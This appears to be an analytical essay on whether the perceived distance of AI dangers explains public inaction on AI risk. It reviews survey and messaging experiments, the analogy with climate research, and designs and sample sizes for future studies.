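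Even this modest correlation is hard to interpret, because the 71 statements mixed good outcomes, such as "AI creates many jobs", with bad ones, such as "AI considers humans as a threat". A person with a high average expects AI to do a lot in the next decade, but not necessarily to do harm. Such people also saw slightly more benefit in AI (*r* = .14), and they were no more positive or negative about it overall. This suggests that people who see AI as imminent also tend to see it as important, for both good and ill. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of apparently the same data, also found no significant relation between how likely the developments seemed and how people valued them.

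The German study also measured perceived risk but not what people wanted done about it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly fills this gap with American data from 2023. Perceived risk and trust had moderate to strong associations with support for slowing AI down and for banning some kinds of it. The association with trust ran in both directions, depending on whom people trusted. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, but trust in industry did not have the same effect.

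Together, the two results don't establish that closeness increases support for regulation by increasing perceived risk. They come from different countries and different questions, and two correlations in a row don't guarantee a third. If closeness correlates with perceived risk at .21, and perceived risk with policy support at .50, then closeness and policy support would correlate at only about .11, assuming they have no other connection. The .50 is invented for illustration, but a higher figure would not change the result much.

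Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, opens its survey with questions on whether AI is a risk or an opportunity for society, how predictable its consequences are and whether it needs regulation. Two more questions, on when respondents expect serious harm and whether they expect to suffer it themselves, would allow a first estimate.

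### Which warnings about AI people respond to

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI, and they present the result as evidence that concrete warnings work better than abstract ones. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw sets of four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages for each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall.

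The ranking can help a campaign choose a theme, but it is weaker evidence about distance, because job loss doesn't only feel nearer than extinction. It is easier to believe, and a remedy for it is easier to imagine. The method also only ranks messages against each other, so an extinction message could come last out of six themes and still persuade more people to sign a petition than no message would, or a jobs message could come first and persuade nobody. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action.

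In three preregistered experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of an AI catastrophe distracts people from problems that already exist, such as biased algorithms. Across the experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or stressed its benefits.

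Huber reports in the university's announcement that people who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present harms. The catastrophic headlines did make people more concerned about catastrophe, so a warning about a remote danger can raise concern without being made local or immediate. Participants were still much more concerned about the immediate harms than about the existential ones. The distance explanation predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people worry more about things they are sure are happening.

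Hoes and Gilardi did not manipulate distance, because their headlines described different dangers, not the same danger as near or far.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a much smaller study of a longer and more intense exposure to the subject. It surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

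Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. That makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the midpoint of one to the midpoint of the next. The mean rose only from about 51 to 57 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times.

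Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

It is hard to generalise from this result. The people who chose to attend a talk with that title were unusual, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, although the two questions were worded slightly differently. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. There was no control group, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who wrote the study with the moderator. They measured opinions straight after the event and did not check whether the changes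 lasted or whether anyone acted on them.

The event did not manipulate distance either. A higher probability means less hypothetical distance, so in one sense the audience came to see extinction as closer. But an hour of argument may also have changed how well people understood the danger, how much they trusted Soares and how frightened they were. Concern also had little room to grow, since the share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority was 93 percent before the event and 96 percent afterwards.

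### Telling people that AI will take jobs sooner

One experiment did vary distance while keeping the danger the same. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the study, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. Each of these groups was given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no timeline. The experiment ran in March 2024, less than three years before the nearest date.

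Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs to AI, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three messages made people more concerned than the control group but had no effect on policy preferences.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the message about 2060 produced a statistically significant increase in worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found this date more credible than the others. That would be a problem for proximising, because a near date can also sound like hype. But the finding is fragile, because one message reaching significance while two others miss it doesn't show that it worked better than they did.

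If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups about 80 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a moderate effect of timing on worry or policy support, but it could have missed a very small one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether distance causes unconcern, because the messages barely changed people's beliefs about when job losses would come, which Menon and Zhang call "stubborn". It also concerned unemployment, which people find easier to imagine than a loss of control over AI, so its results may not apply to the more extreme risks.

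*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a way to make distant dangers feel much closer, though its two preregistered experiments were about science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI risk. Participants worked with an AI system to write a personalised story that placed them in a future affected by the policy problem. The stories increased felt closeness by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations compared with writing about an unrelated topic, and by 0.36 and 0.38 compared with a text written by experts.

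Perceived closeness rose by similar amounts for the two topics, but policy attitudes changed by very different amounts. Compared with the unrelated writing task, attitudes shifted by 0.67 standard deviations for satellite security and by 0.10 for science funding, which was not statistically significant. People may already have had firm views on science funding and none on satellites, or the satellite story may have taught them about a danger they had never heard of.

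## What the climate findings imply for complacency about AI

Anyone who thinks the public neglects AI risk because it feels remote has little direct evidence to cite. Climate research could still provide indirect support, through an argument by analogy:

1. The climate premise: people fail to act on climate change because it feels distant.
2. The similarity premise: AI risk resembles climate change in the ways that matter.
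3. The conclusion: people fail to act on AI risk because it feels distant.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* shows how weak arguments from analogy can be. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. The similarities are real, but they support his conclusion only if they have something to do with why there is life on Earth. Climate change and AI risk are also both global, both could do their worst damage in the future, and nobody can prevent either alone. But these similarities support the conclusion that psychological distance makes people complacent about AI only if distance is what stops people acting on climate change.

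### What the climate premise can supply

The research supports only a weaker version of the climate premise. People who see climate change as distant do somewhat less about it (*r* = −.24), but nobody has established why. Messages that try to make it feel closer barely raise action (*r* = .03). If the same were true of AI, distance would predict about 6 percent of the variation in what people do about AI risk, but it wouldn't explain why most people do nothing.

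A campaigner also can't cite the survey result and ignore the experiments. If AI is similar enough to climate change for the surveys' −.24 to be relevant, then the experiments' .03 is relevant too, and it suggests that messages about nearby AI harms will achieve very little. Such messages could work better for AI than for climate change, but she would need evidence of that difference. Langlais and colleagues already question how well the findings generalise across contexts within climate research, and extending them to AI is a much bigger step.

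### Reasons distance could matter more for AI

Opinions about AI may be less settled, in which case making the danger feel closer could change more minds. The best evidence for this comes from *The As-If Machine*, which tested personalised stories about satellite security and science funding. The stories made the two topics feel closer by similar amounts, but they changed attitudes to satellite security much more. Some evidence suggests that views on science funding were firmer. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and in the control groups political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the variation in attitudes to it, compared with 0.7 percent for satellite security. In the science funding experiment, the stories changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject and had almost no effect on the rest. But the researchers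 did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so something else about the two topics could explain the difference.

It isn't clear which of these topics AI resembles more. Americans split less by party on AI than on climate change. In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. The gap is 16 points, compared with 54 in Gallup's 2026 poll on whether global warming has begun. The polls asked different questions, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that views on AI don't closely follow age or party.

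The general mood about AI, however, has been stable since mid-2023. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent the next summer, and was still 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). The total can stay the same even if people change their minds in opposite directions, and views on particular dangers have moved more. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. People may have decided whether they like AI but not what they think it will do or what governments should do about it.

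There may also be more psychological distance left to remove for AI than for climate change. Most people say that climate change is happening now, but only 27 percent of 3,008 American voters thought in mid-2026 that AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The stories in *The As-If Machine* mainly reduced the number of people who felt an issue had very little to do with their lives.

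However, people who see a danger as remote may not change their minds when told it is near. In the experiment on AI and jobs, giving people different dates barely changed when they expected job losses. And some harms from AI already feel close. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Telling him that automation could affect people like him would add little.

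### Reasons distance could matter less for AI

Theusch also said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone worried about climate change can do many things at home. Sinclair et al. asked 7,624 people about driving less, eating vegetarian meals, donating and volunteering. People worried about AI can also donate and volunteer, but they have no obvious equivalent to driving less. They can refuse to use chatbots, and in a 2025 Gallup survey 64 percent of Americans planned to avoid AI for as long as possible, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025). But one person's refusal hardly affects whether a company trains a more dangerous model.

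If people can do little that is useful about a danger, making it feel closer may only make them more anxious. This would weaken the link between distance and action even if distance strongly affected worry. AI differs less from climate change in this respect than it seems to, though, because one household can't stop global warming either. Signing a petition about AI is also much easier than giving up a car, and *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* suggests that distance does affect easy actions.

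Another difference is that people may doubt an AI catastrophe because they have considered the evidence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", arguing that it rests on dubious assumptions, that a superintelligent system would face many physical limits, and that researchers would have several chances to intervene. This argument may be wrong, but a vivid story about an AI takeover in the reader's home town would not answer it. PauseAI, which thinks the danger is real, notes that people have heard many predictions of the end of the world, all of them false. Someone who discounts the latest prediction for this reason is reasoning from past cases rather than finding the future hard to imagine.

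A person who doubts that humans are changing the climate also disagrees with nearly all climate scientists, whereas AI researchers disagree with each other about the chance of catastrophe. In the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, but the mean was 16 percent because some gave much higher figures than most. A member of the public who says 5 percent is close to the typical researcher, so her answer isn't evidence of a psychological barrier. She might still be wrong to do nothing, since a 5 percent chance of extinction is enormous compared with most risks.

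But doubt can't explain everyone's inaction. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. This version of the distance explanation may be right, but these voters could also feel powerless, like Theusch, or think that no party would handle AI better than another. The poll's headline figures don't distinguish between these possibilities.

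### Why weak support is not a refutation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating an argument. An undercutting defeater takes away your reason for a belief. For example, if a wall looks red and you then learn that all the lamps in the room are red, you lose your reason to believe that the wall is red, but it may still be red. A rebutting defeater, such as seeing the wall look white in daylight, gives you a reason to believe that it isn't red.

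The differences between AI and climate change are reasons to doubt that a fact about one hazard carries over to the other. The climate evidence is also weak, which leaves the argument with a much weaker premise. Neither point shows that psychological distance has no effect on what people do about AI.

A funder who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that distance is a major cause of inaction on AI might raise her estimate to 60 percent after hearing that researchers have proved this for climate change. If she then learns that they haven't proved it, she should return to about 30 percent. She might go slightly lower, because the climate experiments are weak evidence against distance as a cause, but she has no reason to go to zero.

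The climate findings should make a funder more pessimistic about a plan to publish articles on how close AI dangers are. Climate researchers have tested similar messages many times, with little success. AI could be an exception, but the funder would want to see a successful trial before paying for a national campaign.

### What a direct test needs

Researchers could start studying AI directly with a survey. They would need to pick one harm, such as humans losing control of AI, and ask when people expect it, whom they expect it to affect and how likely they think it is. Spatial distance makes little sense for extinction, which would happen everywhere. The questions should be about the harm rather than AI in general, because people can be very familiar with the technology and still see its dangers as remote. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 71 percent of people who used generative AI every day saw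 AI as just another technological advance, compared with 35 percent of those who never used it.

The survey also needs a separate measure of disbelief. Researchers could ask whether people accept particular reasons for doubt, such as physical limits on what machines can do, and then check whether timing and social distance still predict action among people who are equally sceptical. Disbelief could account for much of the correlation between distance and action. For example, if distance and action correlate at −.24, distance and disbelief at .50, and disbelief and action at −.30, the correlation between distance and action among equally sceptical people would be only about −.11.

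An experiment could test more directly whether people fail to act on AI risk because it feels remote or because they have thought about it and doubt it. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a vivid story that sets an AI disaster in their own lives, a reply to the main sceptical arguments, both, or neither. If remoteness is the obstacle, the story should increase action. If considered doubt is, the reply should increase it more than the story does.

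The experiment needs a manipulation check, since Seger and colleagues, among others, have found that attempts to make climate change feel closer often fail. It should also measure whether participants find the story believable. The most common complaint from participants in the satellite experiment was that the story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about an AI takeover could easily have the same problem.

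Concern is a poor main outcome because so many people are already concerned. About eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a message could raise that figure only slightly. Researchers would learn more by asking people to rank AI against other problems, or by letting them donate part of their survey payment to a campaign. *The As-If Machine* came closer to this by asking whether people would vote against a candidate who wanted to cut satellite security funding, but this was still an intention, measured immediately after the story.

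### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if it exists. For a correlation *r* and the usual standard of significance, the number of people needed is approximately

*n* = (2.8 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cutoff for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives 80 percent power. For small correlations *z* is almost the same as *r*, so an effect one-eighth the size needs about 64 times as many people.

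| What the study should detect | *r* (ignoring minus signs) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| A survey correlation as strong as the one for climate | .24 | 134 |
| The same correlation among equally sceptical people, in the example above | .11 | 660 |
| The effect of a message that makes the danger feel 0.90 standard deviations closer | .10 | 800 |
| The effect of a message that makes it feel 0.38 standard deviations closer | .045 | 3,900 |
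| An effect as small as the average climate experiment's | .03 | 8,700 |

The figures for experiments assume two equal groups. The two rows on messages use the shifts in closeness from the satellite experiment. Those rows also assume that the whole climate correlation is causal and would be the same for AI, so they are probably optimistic.

A survey of 134 people is large enough to detect a correlation of .24 but too small to show that no correlation exists. If it found a correlation of exactly zero, the true value could still be anywhere from about −.17 to .17. Studying rare actions takes larger samples. If only 2 percent of people had written to a politician about AI, a correlation that would be .24 on a graded scale of action would shrink to about .08, and detecting it would take about 1,100 people.

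### What the results would mean

If a survey found that distance predicts action even among equally sceptical people, the correlation claim would hold for AI, though the cause would still be unknown. If the correlation disappeared after accounting for disbelief, campaigners would do better to answer people's doubts than to tell them the danger is near. Finding no correlation would suggest that distance doesn't explain why some people do more than others. Distance could still be holding everyone back if nearly all respondents saw the danger as equally remote, but only an experiment could show that.

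The meaning of an experiment's result depends on whether the message changed perceived distance.

| Did the danger feel closer? | Did action rise? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good evidence that distance holds people back, if the control group got the same facts and disbelief did not change |
| Yes | No, but concern did | Distance affects worry, but something else, such as a lack of useful things to do, prevents action |
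| Yes | No, and neither did concern | Evidence against distance as a cause, if the sample was large enough |
| No | Yes | The message works for some other reason, such as new information |
| No | No | The message failed, and the cause is still unknown |

If concern rose but action didn't, researchers could repeat the experiment and give half the participants a specific action to take, such as signing a prewritten letter to their representative. If the story increased action only among people who got the letter, both distance and the lack of an obvious action would have been holding people back.
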